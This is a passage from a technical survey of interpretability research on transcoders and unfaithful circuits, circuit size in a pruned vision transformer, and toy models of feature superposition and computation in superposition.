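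Preferring the sparsest circuit makes it easier to pick an explanation, but it provides no evidence that the explanation is right. Several circuits may be equally small, and one circuit can have many interpretations. Even if there is a single smallest circuit, the network may rely more on a larger one.

How much this matters depends on the purpose. Any explanation that makes correct predictions will do for predicting a network's behavior, even if others work equally well, but finding out whether the network really follows a particular procedure requires ruling out the alternatives. Networks with a few neurons that compute XOR may also exaggerate the problem in one respect, because XOR has only four possible inputs on which researchers can compare explanations.

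### Sparse descriptions that skip steps

The examples so far involve removing parts of a network. Researchers can also replace parts with a sparser substitute, which may compute the same outputs in a different way. A transcoder, for example, is a substitute for an MLP. It resembles an SAE, but it uses a few active features to predict the MLP's output from its input, rather than to reconstruct activations.

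Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a simple example. The model to be explained computes the absolute value of each of its inputs with two neurons:

$$|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x).$$

A transcoder trained on random inputs learns almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made 5% of the training data a single repeated input, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned an extra feature that recognises this input and produces the right answer for it.

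The original model doesn't treat the repeated input specially, so the extra feature represents memorisation that the model doesn't do. The sparsity penalty favours this feature because the memorised answer needs only one active feature, while the true method needs three for this input, one for each 1. In Olah's experiments, these false features appeared only when the data contained repetition and the training rewarded sparsity. Olah largely removed them by also training the transcoder to match how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its inputs, but describes the work as very preliminary.

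Cross-layer transcoders are less constrained to follow the original model's computation. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the outputs of that layer and every later one. Researchers designed them this way so that a concept that persists through many layers needs only one feature, which makes circuits smaller. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows that they can also leave out steps the model actually performs.

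The researchers set the weights of a two-layer network by hand to compute

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d),$$

with +1 for true and −1 for false. Four neurons in the first layer detect the ways in which the members of a pair can differ. For example, $\text{ReLU}(a-b-1)$ is 1 if $a$ is true and $b$ is false, and 0 otherwise. The second layer has one neuron, which adds up the four outputs, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. It gives 1 if both pairs differ and 0 if only one does.

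The cross-layer transcoder reproduced the network perfectly on all 16 possible inputs without using any second-layer features. It learned a lookup table of eight features in the first layer. Four detected the four inputs that make the whole expression true and wrote the final answer directly. The other four detected when the two values in one of the pairs matched. Cutting the link between the real network's two layers destroys its answer, but the transcoder's circuit contains no such link. An ordinary transcoder, which has separate features for each layer, recovered both steps.

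The sparsity penalty encourages the shortcut because having a feature that is already active in the first layer write to more layers adds much less to the penalty than activating new features in those layers. When a feature writes equally strongly to each layer, one common version of the penalty grows with the square root of the number of layers, so writing to four layers instead of one only doubles the penalty.

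How often this happens in language models is less certain. In GPT-2, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while ordinary transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. The two methods also produced different explanations of how Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, completes a passage from a well-known software licence with the word "sell". Ordinary transcoders showed general features for present-tense verbs working alongside memorised details, but the cross-layer version showed almost pure memorisation.

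The researchers changed "sell" to "selling" by adjusting the verb features, and the same adjustment worked on a licence they had made up. This suggests that the general features are real and that the cross-layer transcoder missed them. But the researchers acknowledge that they don't know the model's true computation, so the cross-layer account could still be right in this case.

In a comment on the study, Drori suggested giving the toy network inputs other than +1 and −1 to see whether the transcoder's answers differ from the network's. Drori cares about unfaithful circuits only if they lead to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. One of the researchers replied that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions, because two procedures can agree on every input and still work differently, as repeated addition and long multiplication do.

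## A pruned vision transformer, compared at five levels

Sparse training gave language models smaller circuits, but it takes far more compute than pruning a finished model. If pruning also made circuits smaller, researchers could skip the sparse training. The pruning studies by Frankle and Bau and others scored single units or heatmaps, so they don't show whether pruning shrinks circuits. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang tested a pruned vision transformer at five levels: weights, single neurons, SAE features, circuits and heatmaps.

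Zhang published a first version in March 2026 and a revision in November that added a control and compared circuits more strictly. In the revision, pruning made the weights more modular, but the model became no simpler at the other four levels.

### Pruning by weight and input

The main model, DeiT-III, sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. It cuts each image into 196 patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. Its 12 blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP, contain about 85 million weights.

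Zhang pruned some copies by magnitude and most with a method called Wanda. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, developed Wanda because magnitude pruning often fails badly on large language models. In these models, a few inputs to a layer can be about 100 times larger than the rest, so even a small weight on one of them can matter a great deal. Wanda therefore multiplies the size of each weight by the size of its input:

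$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2.$$

$W_{ij}$ is the weight connecting input $j$ to neuron $i$, and $\lVert X_j \rVert_2$ is the size of that input, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared values over a sample of data. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 0.1 on an input of size 50 and a weight of 0.5 on an input of size 2. The weights' scores are 5 and 1, so Wanda removes the larger weight, while magnitude pruning would remove the smaller one.

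Wanda's score is related to Hassibi and Stork's estimate of the damage from removing a weight, but takes less compute to calculate. Sun and colleagues show that if we consider only the change in one neuron's output and ignore interactions between weights, the estimate reduces to the square of the score, apart from a constant factor.

Wanda ranks each weight only against the others that feed the same neuron, so every neuron loses the same share. Sun and colleagues tested it on OPT-13B, a language model with 13 billion parameters. When they removed 20% of the weights by magnitude, the model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose from about 10 to about 9,000. With Wanda it stayed at about 10, without any retraining. Wanda also beat magnitude pruning on an image classifier from the DeiT family, especially when removing 70% or 80% of the weights.

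### Separating pruning from retraining

After pruning, Zhang trained each model for two more passes through ImageNet to recover accuracy, keeping the removed weights at zero. Some models learned from the correct labels (finetuning), while others learned to reproduce the original model's probabilities for all classes (distillation).

This extra training could change how interpretable a model looks, so Zhang also finetuned an unpruned copy of the original model in the same way. Comparing this copy with the original shows the effect of finetuning, and comparing it with a pruned and finetuned model shows the effect of pruning. The distilled models don't need a control like this, because the original already matches its own probabilities and would learn nothing from being distilled on them.

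| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 83.7% |
| Finetuned without pruning | 81.6% |
| 70% removed by Wanda, finetuned | 80.4% |
| 70% removed by magnitude, finetuned | 80.3% |
| 90% removed by Wanda, finetuned | 61.5% |

The models with 70% of their weights removed are close enough to the control in accuracy for a fair comparison. Those with 90% removed are much less accurate, so any change in their interpretability could come from their poor performance.

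The first version of the study lacked this control and compared the pruned models only with the original. The original's heatmaps scored 0.599, and those of the model with 10% of its weights removed scored about 0.70, so light pruning seemed to improve them. The revision shows that finetuning alone raises the score to 0.708, so pruning doesn't explain the improvement.

The same doubt applies to earlier reports of better heatmaps after light pruning. Cassano and colleagues repeated the training schedule after every round of pruning, and Suwal and colleagues finetuned their pruned networks. Without an unpruned network given the same extra training, we can't tell whether the pruning or the training improved the heatmaps.

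### Neurons, features and heatmaps

For each class, Zhang selected the units with the most influence on the model's score for that class. One measure, discriminability, is the probability that a unit's activation correctly distinguishes a random image of the class from a random image of another class, where chance is 0.5. A unit that reliably turns off for the class scores as well as one that reliably turns on.

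Another measure, label entropy, describes how widely a unit's activation spreads over classes:

$$H(u) = -\sum_c P_u(c)\,\log P_u(c),$$

where $P_u(c)$ is the share of unit $u$'s activation that comes from images of class $c$. A unit that responded to only one class would score 0, and one that responded equally to all 1,000 would score 6.91. The original model's average of 3.23 is what a unit would score if it responded equally to about 25 classes.

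To test heatmaps, Zhang started with a blank image and added pixels from most to least important according to the heatmap. The insertion score is the model's average confidence as pixels are added, so it is high if the pixels that matter most to the model come first.

| Measure | Original | Finetuned without pruning | 70% removed by Wanda, finetuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminability of units | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
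| Label entropy of units | 3.23 | 3.40 | 3.39 |
| Variation in activations captured by an SAE | 99.3% | 96.1% | 94.1% |
| Insertion score | 0.599 | 0.708 | 0.662 |
| Insertion score divided by confidence | 0.770 | 0.790 | 0.766 |

Finetuning lowered discriminability by 0.080, and pruning then raised it by 0.018. Someone who compared the pruned model with the original would wrongly conclude that pruning made units worse at separating classes. Even a gentler finetune, which left accuracy at 83.0%, lowered discriminability to 0.798. In DeiT-B, an older relative of DeiT-III, pruning lowered discriminability, so the direction of this small effect depends on the model.

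The SAE results are harder to interpret because Zhang had to train a separate SAE for each model. Finetuning and pruning lowered the discriminability of DeiT-III's SAE features by similar amounts. But the SAEs reconstructed the pruned models' activations less accurately, and 68% to 86% of their features never became active. A difference between two sets of features could therefore come from the SAEs or from the models.

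The insertion score rises after finetuning largely because the finetuned model is more confident. The original model assigns its chosen class an average probability of 0.78, and the finetuned model assigns 0.89. A more confident model scores higher even if its heatmaps highlight the same pixels. After Zhang divided each image's score by the model's confidence, most of the apparent improvement disappeared.

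The opposite test, which deletes the most important pixels first, can also mislead if a model loses confidence whichever pixels are deleted. A low score normally means that the heatmap found the pixels the model needs. The finetuned model with 90% of its weights removed scores 0.084, compared with 0.216 for the original. But when pixels are deleted in random order, the pruned model still scores only 0.093, compared with 0.394 for the original, so its low score is little evidence that its heatmaps are better.

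Finetuning does not account for all of the changes. In the distilled models, heavier pruning made units less selective as measured by label entropy, which rose from 3.23 to 3.55 with 70% of the weights removed and to 3.86 with 90% removed.

### More modular weights

Zhang measured modularity with the n-cut that Filan and colleagues used, dividing the neurons and residual channels of each MLP block into 12 clusters. The modularity gap is how far a model's n-cut falls below the average for 20 copies with shuffled weights. A larger gap means the weights split into modules more cleanly than would be expected by chance.

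The average gap was 0.27 in both the original and the finetuned dense model, so finetuning can't explain the larger gaps after pruning. Pruning with Wanda raised the gap to 0.54 at 70% of weights removed and to 1.03 at 90%. Magnitude pruning had a similar effect, with a gap of 0.48 at 70%.

The increase is large in relative terms but modest in absolute terms. Dividing the gap by the 12 clusters gives the difference in the average share of a cluster's connection strength that goes to other clusters. In the original model, that share is 2 percentage points lower than in a shuffled copy. With 90% of the weights removed, the difference is about 9 points.

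The positions of the surviving weights seem to matter more than their sizes, at least up to 70% pruning. When Zhang shuffled only the surviving weights and left the zeros in place, the gap was 0.33 at both 10% and 70% pruning. The gap grew only with heavier pruning, reaching 0.48 at 90%.

### How to compare circuits fairly

If modular weights meant modular computation, a pruned model might need fewer nodes to recognise a class, or share fewer nodes between classes. To test this, Zhang extracted a circuit for each of 100 classes, using learned on/off switches like those Gao and colleagues used for language models.

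Each block has 6,180 nodes. These are 3,072 MLP neurons, 3,072 channels across four points where the block normalises activations or a layer produces its output, and 36 nodes for the query, key and value of each of 12 attention heads. The 12 blocks have 74,160 nodes in total. Pruning weights does not change this number.

A circuit has to reproduce the model's own decision about whether an image belongs to the class, even when that decision is wrong. Zhang found that circuits trained on the correct labels can learn rules that the model doesn't follow. One test searched for a circuit that would treat images of an unrelated class as members of the target class. The resulting circuit used 19% of the original model's nodes and was 92.9% accurate on new images, which resembles Drori's circuit for a nonsense task. Using the model's own decisions removes the reward for learning a different classifier,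 even a better one.

After removing nodes, the search must also stop layer normalisation from magnifying whatever remains. Freezing the divisors at the full model's values, as Drori did, caused numerical overflow, and nine circuits collapsed to zero nodes. The overflow occurred because replacing nodes with their averages sometimes made activations much larger than normal, and these were then divided by a fixed small number.

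Zhang instead used a clamp, which divides by

$$\max(s_{\text{clean}}, s),$$

where $s_{\text{clean}}$ is the full model's divisor on the same image and $s$ is the divisor after removing nodes. If the full model divides by 5 and the circuit's own divisor would be 0.25, the clamp divides by 5, so normalisation can't turn a weak signal into a strong one. If the circuit's own divisor is 10, the clamp uses 10 and avoids the overflow.

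To see whether the clamp affects the verdict, Zhang scored the same circuits with and without it on 20 classes. The table gives the difference in size from the original model's circuits, in percentage points of all nodes:

| Distilled model | With the clamp | Without the clamp |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of weights removed | +0.77 | −0.18 |
| 90% of weights removed | +0.29 | −2.32 |

Without the clamp, the pruned models' circuits look smaller. The circuits of the original model and the model with 70% removed lose much more fidelity than those of the model with 90% removed, so they need more nodes to reach the same score. Only the +0.77 is statistically distinguishable from zero. Zhang didn't search for new circuits without the clamp in this test, and a new search might have found different ones. So the conclusion that pruned circuits are no smaller depends on the clamp being the right correction.

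### Matching circuits by agreement beyond chance

A circuit can always be made smaller if it is allowed to be less accurate, so Zhang compared circuits that were equally faithful to their own models. The simplest measure of faithfulness, the share of images on which the circuit and the model agree, can give a useless circuit a high score. If a weak model calls only 10 of 100 images "goldfish", a circuit that calls none of them "goldfish" still agrees with the model on 90% of the images.

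Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

In the goldfish example, chance agreement is also 90%, so $\kappa$ is 0. If the model and the circuit each labeled half of the images "goldfish" and agreed on 90% of all images, chance agreement would be 50% and $\kappa$ would be 0.8.

For each class, Zhang ranked the nodes in every model's circuit and tested smaller versions that kept only the highest-ranked nodes. The target was the lowest $\kappa$ among the models' full circuits, and each model's circuit size was the size of its smallest version that reached this target. The targets averaged 0.69 across classes.

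This choice matters most for the models with 90% of their weights removed, which often fail to recognise a class. When Zhang matched circuits by raw agreement, the distilled model's circuits appeared to contain 14.2% of the nodes, about half a percentage point less than the original's. But when Zhang matched them by $\kappa$, they contained 15.9%, about 0.8 percentage points more than the original's.

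Even the order of the training images can distort the result. When the search processed all images of a class before the others, this distilled model's circuits were 6.1 points larger than the original's on 20 classes. With a shuffled order, they were 1.5 points larger.

### The pruned circuits are no smaller

With these precautions, the original model's circuits contain 15.0% of the nodes on average, or about 11,100. Those of the four Wanda models contain between 15.6% and 15.9%:

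| Weights removed | Recovery | Extra nodes, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Distillation | 0.57 | 0.37 to 0.78 |
| 70% | Finetuning | 0.75 | 0.50 to 1.00 |
| 90% | Distillation | 0.84 | 0.36 to 1.31 |
| 90% | Finetuning | 0.72 | 0.23 to 1.19 |

The increases are small, at most about 620 nodes, but they all count against the idea that pruning simplifies decisions. Finetuning alone added about 0.24 points, and pruning to 70% added another 0.58. Magnitude pruning to 70% enlarged circuits more, by 2.1 points. Zhang compared 20 classes in DeiT-B and again found larger circuits on average after pruning, though some of the differences could be due to chance.

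The circuits for different classes also didn't separate, even though the weights had become more modular. About 2.7% of the original model's nodes appeared in the circuits of at least 90% of the classes, compared with 3.1% in the distilled model with 90% of its weights removed. Circuits for related classes, such as two kinds of bird, overlapped slightly more than those for unrelated classes, and pruning barely changed the difference.

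Pruned models are more fragile than the original: replacing random nodes with their averages lowers their accuracy more. This may contribute to their larger circuits, but it doesn't fully explain them. The finetuned models with 70% of their weights removed by Wanda and by magnitude pruning are about equally fragile, but their circuits grew by 0.8 and 2.1 points, respectively.

Zhang also tried replacing removed nodes with activations from an image of another class instead of averages. The distilled model with 70% removed still had larger circuits, but the difference for the one with 90% removed was too small to distinguish from zero, so the result for 70% is more secure.

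The absolute sizes are less reliable than the differences. Doubling the search's penalty on nodes produced circuits that reached the same $\kappa$ with about 7 percentage points fewer nodes, in both the original and the distilled models. So 15% is not the minimum size needed to reach that $\kappa$. But the pruned models' circuits were still larger at each of three penalties.

### Counting edges or counting nodes

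The same circuits are much simpler by weight count after pruning, but this is because pruning removed weights throughout the model. The original model's circuits contain about 19 million weights, or 22.8% of its total. The circuits contain about a third as many weights after 70% pruning and about a ninth as many after 90%. As a share of the remaining weights, the pruned circuits are larger than the original's by 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points.

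The counts differ because pruning can remove weights from a circuit without removing nodes. Suppose a circuit has 1,000 nodes and 10,000 weights, and pruning removes 70% of the weights evenly. The circuit now has 3,000 weights, but the model's decision may still depend on all 1,000 nodes.

The first version of the study already contained this conflict. Removing 70% of the weights made circuits much simpler by edge count but more complex by node count. They went from 32.4% to 12.9% of the original number of edges, while their share of nodes rose from 29.0% to 41.6%. Zhang warned even then that the fall in edges partly reflected the pruning itself. In the revision's stricter comparison, the share of nodes rises by less than one percentage point.

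Fewer edges can still help someone who traces connections by hand, but an edge count can't show that pruning concentrated the computation into fewer parts. The 16-fold reduction that Gao and colleagues found is also a reduction in edges. But Drori's replication counted nodes, and the sparse models still mostly had smaller circuits. So sparse training still has some benefit when circuits are measured in nodes, but pruning the vision transformer does not.

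### Putting the weights back

All these comparisons assume that the circuits contain what the model uses to recognise a class. Zhang tested this with an intervention not used in the search. After pruning a model to 70% without retraining, Zhang restored removed weights that connect two nodes in one class's original circuit and measured how well the model then recognised that class.

After pruning with Wanda, Zhang restored only 3.6% of all the weights in the model's blocks. This undid 93% of the damage to the class, raising average accuracy from 70% to 84%. In the same test after magnitude pruning, restoring weights undid about four-fifths of the damage.

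Restoring any 3.6% of the weights might help, so Zhang tried several alternatives. Restoring weights between randomly chosen nodes undid at most 22% of the damage. Zhang also restored equal numbers of weights inside and outside the circuit, matched by layer and Wanda importance score. Those inside undid 94% of the damage, compared with 8% for those outside, and did better for all 100 classes.

The repair was also specific to the class. Restoring a class's circuit raised the share of other images that the model assigned to that class by only 0.1 percentage points. A model could also recognise more zebras by labelling every image a zebra, and some alternative ways of choosing weights had roughly this effect.

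This is good evidence that the circuits are more than artefacts of the search. A nonsense circuit like Drori's could score well when the rest of the model is turned off, but its weights would be unlikely to repair a real ability in a working model. However, the test covers only the original model's circuits, not those of the pruned models. It also shows which parts a class depends on, but not how those parts recognise it.

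Classes with larger circuits in the original model also tended to lose more accuracy after pruning, with a correlation of 0.44 in the finetuned model after Wanda removed 90% of its weights. Adding circuit size to other known predictors clearly improved predictions of this loss for new classes only with magnitude pruning.

### Measures that don't move together

Zhang also checked whether a class that became easier to interpret at one level became easier at others. For each class, Zhang compared how 70% pruning changed neurons, SAE features, circuits and heatmaps. The changes were mostly unrelated. For example, the correlation between changes in neuron discriminability and circuit size was −0.14, indistinguishable from zero.

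Measuring only neurons would therefore reveal little about how pruning changed circuits. Noise probably isn't the main reason, since circuit sizes and heatmap scores were fairly stable when Zhang measured them twice.

### Can training do what pruning can't?

Zhang hypothesises that a model trained with sparse weights can organise its computation around them, while pruning comes too late to do this. A finished dense model has already spread its computation over many nodes. Pruning removes connections between those nodes, and brief retraining repairs the damage without reorganising the computation.

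In an intermediate case, *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) took a finished GPT-2 and continued training it to use fewer attention connections. On two tasks, the important attention heads partly overlapped with those of the original model, but the attention patterns matched only to a limited degree. The researchers conclude that the model reorganised its computation instead of just losing unimportant connections. If so, training for sparsity may not have to start from the beginning, as long as it lasts long enough.

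A result from Yan and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. They replaced all 48 attention and MLP weight matrices in a trained GPT-2 with products of sparse matrices, then briefly trained the nonzero values. They also trained a model with the same number of nonzero weights from scratch. The two models predicted text about equally well, although the converted one used less than 1% as much training data. On two of four tasks, the models' circuits had similar numbers of edges. On the other two, removing the circuits barely hurt the model trained from scratch but did hurt the converted model.

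However, Yan and colleagues changed the nodes as well as the connections. Their nodes are new units between the two sparse matrices, whereas Zhang kept the model's original nodes. A dense model's computation might look simpler in new units even if pruning can't simplify it in the original ones. Their comparison model was also only moderately sparse, with about 68% of its weights at zero.

The amount of sparsity could explain the different results. Zhang's most heavily pruned models keep 1 weight in 10, while Gao and colleagues' sparsest language models keep 1 in 1,000. The tasks also differ, and recognising a zebra from any angle may need far more features than choosing between two quotation marks.

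Researchers could test the hypothesis directly by training one vision transformer with sparse weights from the start, pruning another to the same sparsity, and using Zhang's method to compare their circuits at equal accuracy. If the hypothesis is right, the model trained sparse should have circuits with fewer nodes. Repeating the comparison at several levels of sparsity would show whether it matters when sparsity is imposed or only how many weights remain.

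For now, the evidence against pruning comes from two closely related models trained on labelled ImageNet photographs, with 100 classes that Zhang chose by hand. The circuits reproduce their models' decisions only moderately well, and they vary with the order of the training images. Two searches on the same model found circuits of similar size that shared only 65% of their combined nodes. Each circuit has about 11,000 nodes, far too many for a person to read. Nobody has tested whether people can predict the pruned model's decisions better than the original's.

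## A toy network with more features than dimensions

Zhang's pruning removed weights but kept every node. Another way to simplify a network is to give its layers fewer neurons. This can make the network harder to interpret, because the same features then have to share fewer dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, built a toy model that shows when this happens. They create its features themselves, so they can check how the network stores each one. They couldn't do this for every feature in a real language model, because nobody has a full list of them.

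### Squeezing features through a narrow layer

The input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, one per feature. Each is zero most of the time. With probability $p$ the feature is active, and its value is then a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into $m$ hidden numbers and tries to restore it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction that represents feature $i$ in the hidden layer, and $b$ is a list of biases. Before the bias and the ReLU, the network's reading of feature $i$ is

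$$\|W_i\|^2 x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (W_i \cdot W_j)\, x_j.$$

The sum is interference from other features, and it is zero if their directions are at right angles to $W_i$. The loss adds up the squared errors, each weighted by its feature's importance.

Without the ReLU, storing more features than dimensions never lowers the loss, so the network represents the $m$ most important features and doesn't represent the rest. The ReLU changes this. If two features point in opposite directions, activating one gives a negative reading for the other, which the ReLU sets to zero. A negative bias can also remove small positive interference, though it weakens the real signals too.

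### Two features in one dimension

The smallest example has two equally important features and one hidden dimension. Suppose the network stores them in opposite directions, with $W = (1, -1)$ and no bias. The hidden number is $x_1 - x_2$, and the outputs are $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$.

If only one feature is active, the network restores both values exactly. With $x_1 = 0.6$ and $x_2 = 0$, the outputs are 0.6 and 0. If both are active, with values 0.6 and 0.2, the outputs are 0.4 and 0. Each output is wrong by 0.2, the smaller of the two inputs.

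When both features are active, the squared errors therefore add up to $2s^2$, where $s$ is the smaller value. The smaller of two random numbers between 0 and 1 has density $2(1-s)$, so the average of $s^2$ is

$$\int_0^1 2s^2(1-s)\,ds = \frac{2}{3} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{6}.$$

Both features are active with probability $p^2$, so sharing costs $p^2 \times 2 \times \tfrac{1}{6} = p^2/3$ on average.

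The alternative is to store only the first feature, with $W = (1, 0)$, and use the bias to predict the second by its mean, $p/2$. The first feature then has no error, and the average squared error on the second is its variance:

$$E[x_2^2] - (E[x_2])^2 = \frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4}.$$

Sharing is better when $p^2/3 < p/3 - p^2/4$. Dividing by $p$ and collecting terms gives $7p/12 < 1/3$, or $p < 4/7$.

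| Chance that each feature is active | Cost of sharing | Cost of storing one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.213 | 0.107 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.104 |
| 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.031 |
| 0.01 | 0.00003 | 0.003 |

Sharing causes errors only when both features are active at once. For rare features this hardly ever happens, whereas ignoring a feature causes an error every time it is active.

The exact threshold depends on the setup. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, analyze a version where features are either 0 or 1 and the network predicts 0 for the missing one. In that version, sharing is better when $p$ is below 1/2. They also show that a purely linear readout of the shared dimension explains only half the variation in each feature, however rare the features are. A linear probe, which is a simple readout trained to detect a feature, could therefore score poorly even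 though the network recovers the feature almost perfectly.

### A sudden switch between solutions

Elhage and colleagues also varied how important the second feature was. If its importance is $I$ times the first feature's, sharing costs $(1+I)p^2/6$ and ignoring the second feature costs $I(p/3 - p^2/4)$. For $p$ below 4/7, sharing therefore beats ignoring the second feature when

$$I > \frac{2p}{4-5p}.$$

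The second feature must be at least 67% as important as the first to be worth storing when $p = 0.5$, but only 6% as important when $p = 0.1$.

At this threshold the best weights jump from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, -1)$. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, by analogy with ice melting. The boundaries they calculated agreed well with the networks they trained at many combinations of rarity and importance. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) found a similar pattern in a different toy model.

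In a version of the model without biases, Tom McGrath found another way to use one dimension. Both features point in the same direction, so the network stores their sum and predicts half of it for each. In the example above, the loss is $p/3 - p^2/4$, the same as for storing one feature, so the threshold of 4/7 stays the same.

### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

With more features, the arrangements become more elaborate. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store five features of different importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important ones in separate dimensions. When each was active 20% of the time, it stored four features as two opposite pairs and left out the fifth. At 10%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

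Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with a value of 1 produces a reading of about 0.31 for each of its neighbours. The network reduced this interference with a small negative bias and lengthened its weight vectors to compensate for the bias.

To measure how much of a dimension each feature gets, Elhage and colleagues defined its dimensionality, which can be written as

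$$D_i = \frac{\|W_i\|^4}{\|W_i\|^4 + \sum_{j \neq i} (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}.$$

The sum measures how much the feature's direction overlaps with the others. If every direction has length one, a feature with a dimension to itself scores 1. Each feature in an opposite pair scores $1/(1+1) = 1/2$, and each feature in a triangle scores $1/(1+\tfrac14+\tfrac14) = 2/3$.

In a network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the scores clustered at a few fractions, including 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for opposite pairs and 2/5 for pentagons. Pairs persisted over a wide range of feature rarity. Elhage and colleagues suspected that these neat shapes were partly a peculiarity of the toy model. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) later proved that when features use all the available capacity in this model, they sort into separate subspaces and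 interfere only with others in the same subspace.

Which features share a dimension depends on how they occur in the data. In the toy model, features that occurred together tended to get directions at right angles, and features that never occurred together tended to get opposite directions. This limits interference, but features that share a dimension may then have little in common. Ivanov and colleagues point out that other features, such as the days of the week, may share dimensions because they are related. Separating these completely would lose information about how they relate to each other.

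### From mixed directions to mixed neurons

Rotating the hidden layer of this model, along with its weights, doesn't change the output, so no single hidden number has a special role. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues applied a ReLU to each hidden number as well. They gave the new network ten features of decreasing importance and five neurons, trained 1,000 copies for each setting and examined the one with the lowest loss:

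| Chance that each feature is active | Neurons that represent one feature | Features stored |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | 5 |
| 20–50% | 3 | 6 |
| 15% | 2 | 7 |
| 12% | 1 | 7 |
| 5–8% | 0 | 8 |
| 4% or less | 0 | 10 |

The network had five neurons throughout, but the number of monosemantic neurons fell from five to zero as the features became rarer. In the last row, each of the ten features corresponds to a different pair of neurons. A network with few neurons can therefore have none that are easy to interpret.

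Networks can also compute with features in superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained one with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. The straightforward method uses two neurons per feature, so it could handle only 20 features. Each neuron was used for a single feature when features were active at least 30% of the time, and for many features when they were active 0.1% of the time.

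The researchers worked out how two features shared a neuron in one case with only a little superposition. The neuron receives feature A with a weight of 2 and feature B with a weight of −½, and its output weights are ½ for A and 2 for B. If B is −1, the neuron's activation is ½, which gives the correct output of 1 for B but also a false signal of ¼ for A. If A is 1, the activation is 2, which gives the correct output of 1 for A but also a false signal of 4 for B. Another neuron cancels the false signal for B by pushing B's output below zero, which the final ReLU turns into zero. Someone who studied only one of these neurons would misunderstand what the pair does.

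### What happens when a layer gets narrower

Suppose a task has 20 equally important features, each active 10% of the time. A layer with 20 dimensions can store them all separately. A layer with ten dimensions can store two features in opposite directions along each dimension, with a total loss of about 0.03, or store ten features and ignore the other ten, with a loss of about 0.31. Training to reduce the loss therefore favours storing the features in pairs, which is a form of superposition. The narrower layer is simpler by number of dimensions, but it no longer has a separate dimension for each feature.

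When features far outnumbered dimensions in the toy model, doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features stored. Halving the number of dimensions would therefore halve the number of stored features and leave the number per dimension unchanged, so narrowing a layer doesn't increase superposition indefinitely. But a network that loses useful features also performs worse. Among networks that do the task equally well, a narrower one has to keep the features and store more of them per dimension.

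The training loss also affects how a network allocates neurons to features. Shi and colleagues describe experiments in which a network with 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 rare features. With squared error, it computed half of the features and ignored the rest. With errors raised to the fourth power instead, each feature used five to seven neurons and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. The fourth power penalises large errors more heavily, so ignoring a feature completely raises the loss too much. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) interprets this solution as computation in superposition. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) runs a more realistic test of narrowing by training 1,024 neurons to copy a language-model layer with 8,192.

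### Rare features and sparse activity

Sparse features, which are rare in the data, encourage superposition. Training a layer to have sparse activity, so that only a few of its neurons are active at once, can reduce it instead.

Elhage and colleagues removed superposition from their toy models by adding an L1 penalty on the hidden activations. This raised the loss, because the hidden layer no longer represented features that weren't important enough to offset the penalty. A wider layer could give more features dimensions of their own.

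The two-feature example shows that width and activity are different constraints. If each feature is independently active 10% of the time, a dimension shared by both is active 19% of the time. Two separate dimensions are each active 10% of the time, for a total of 20%. Sharing therefore halves the number of dimensions but barely changes the total activity. If a network used computing power only for active neurons, giving each feature its own neuron would use almost no extra computing power.

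Mixture-of-experts models come closer to this than ordinary networks because they skip most of their neurons on each input. Elhage and colleagues therefore expected such models to have less superposition, though they didn't test this.

### How far can a network compress its computation?

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) studies how many neurons and parameters a network needs to compute features in superposition. In its main task, each input feature is true or false, and the network computes an ordered list of $m'$ outputs, each the AND of a chosen pair of inputs.

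The lower bound comes from counting the possible versions of the task. One network design must be able to compute all of them, given suitable parameters. With 1,000 different pairs, there are $1{,}000!$ possible orders for the outputs, and each needs different parameters. Distinguishing that many possibilities takes $\log_2(1{,}000!)$, or about 8,530 bits. If each parameter uses eight bits, the network needs at least 1,067 parameters.

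In general, the parameters need on the order of $m' \log m'$ bits. With a fixed number of bits per parameter and a fixed number of square layers, the network needs at least on the order of

$$\sqrt{m' \log m'}$$

neurons. A bound of the same order holds even if the network gives wrong answers on a fixed share of a chosen set of inputs, as long as that share is below half.

Adler and Shavit also designed a network that nearly reaches the limit, using on the order of $\sqrt{m'}\log m'$ neurons. For outputs whose inputs appear in few pairs, the method works as follows:

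1. Assign each output a random group of neurons. The groups can overlap.
2. Connect both of the output's inputs to every neuron in its group and give each neuron a bias of −1.
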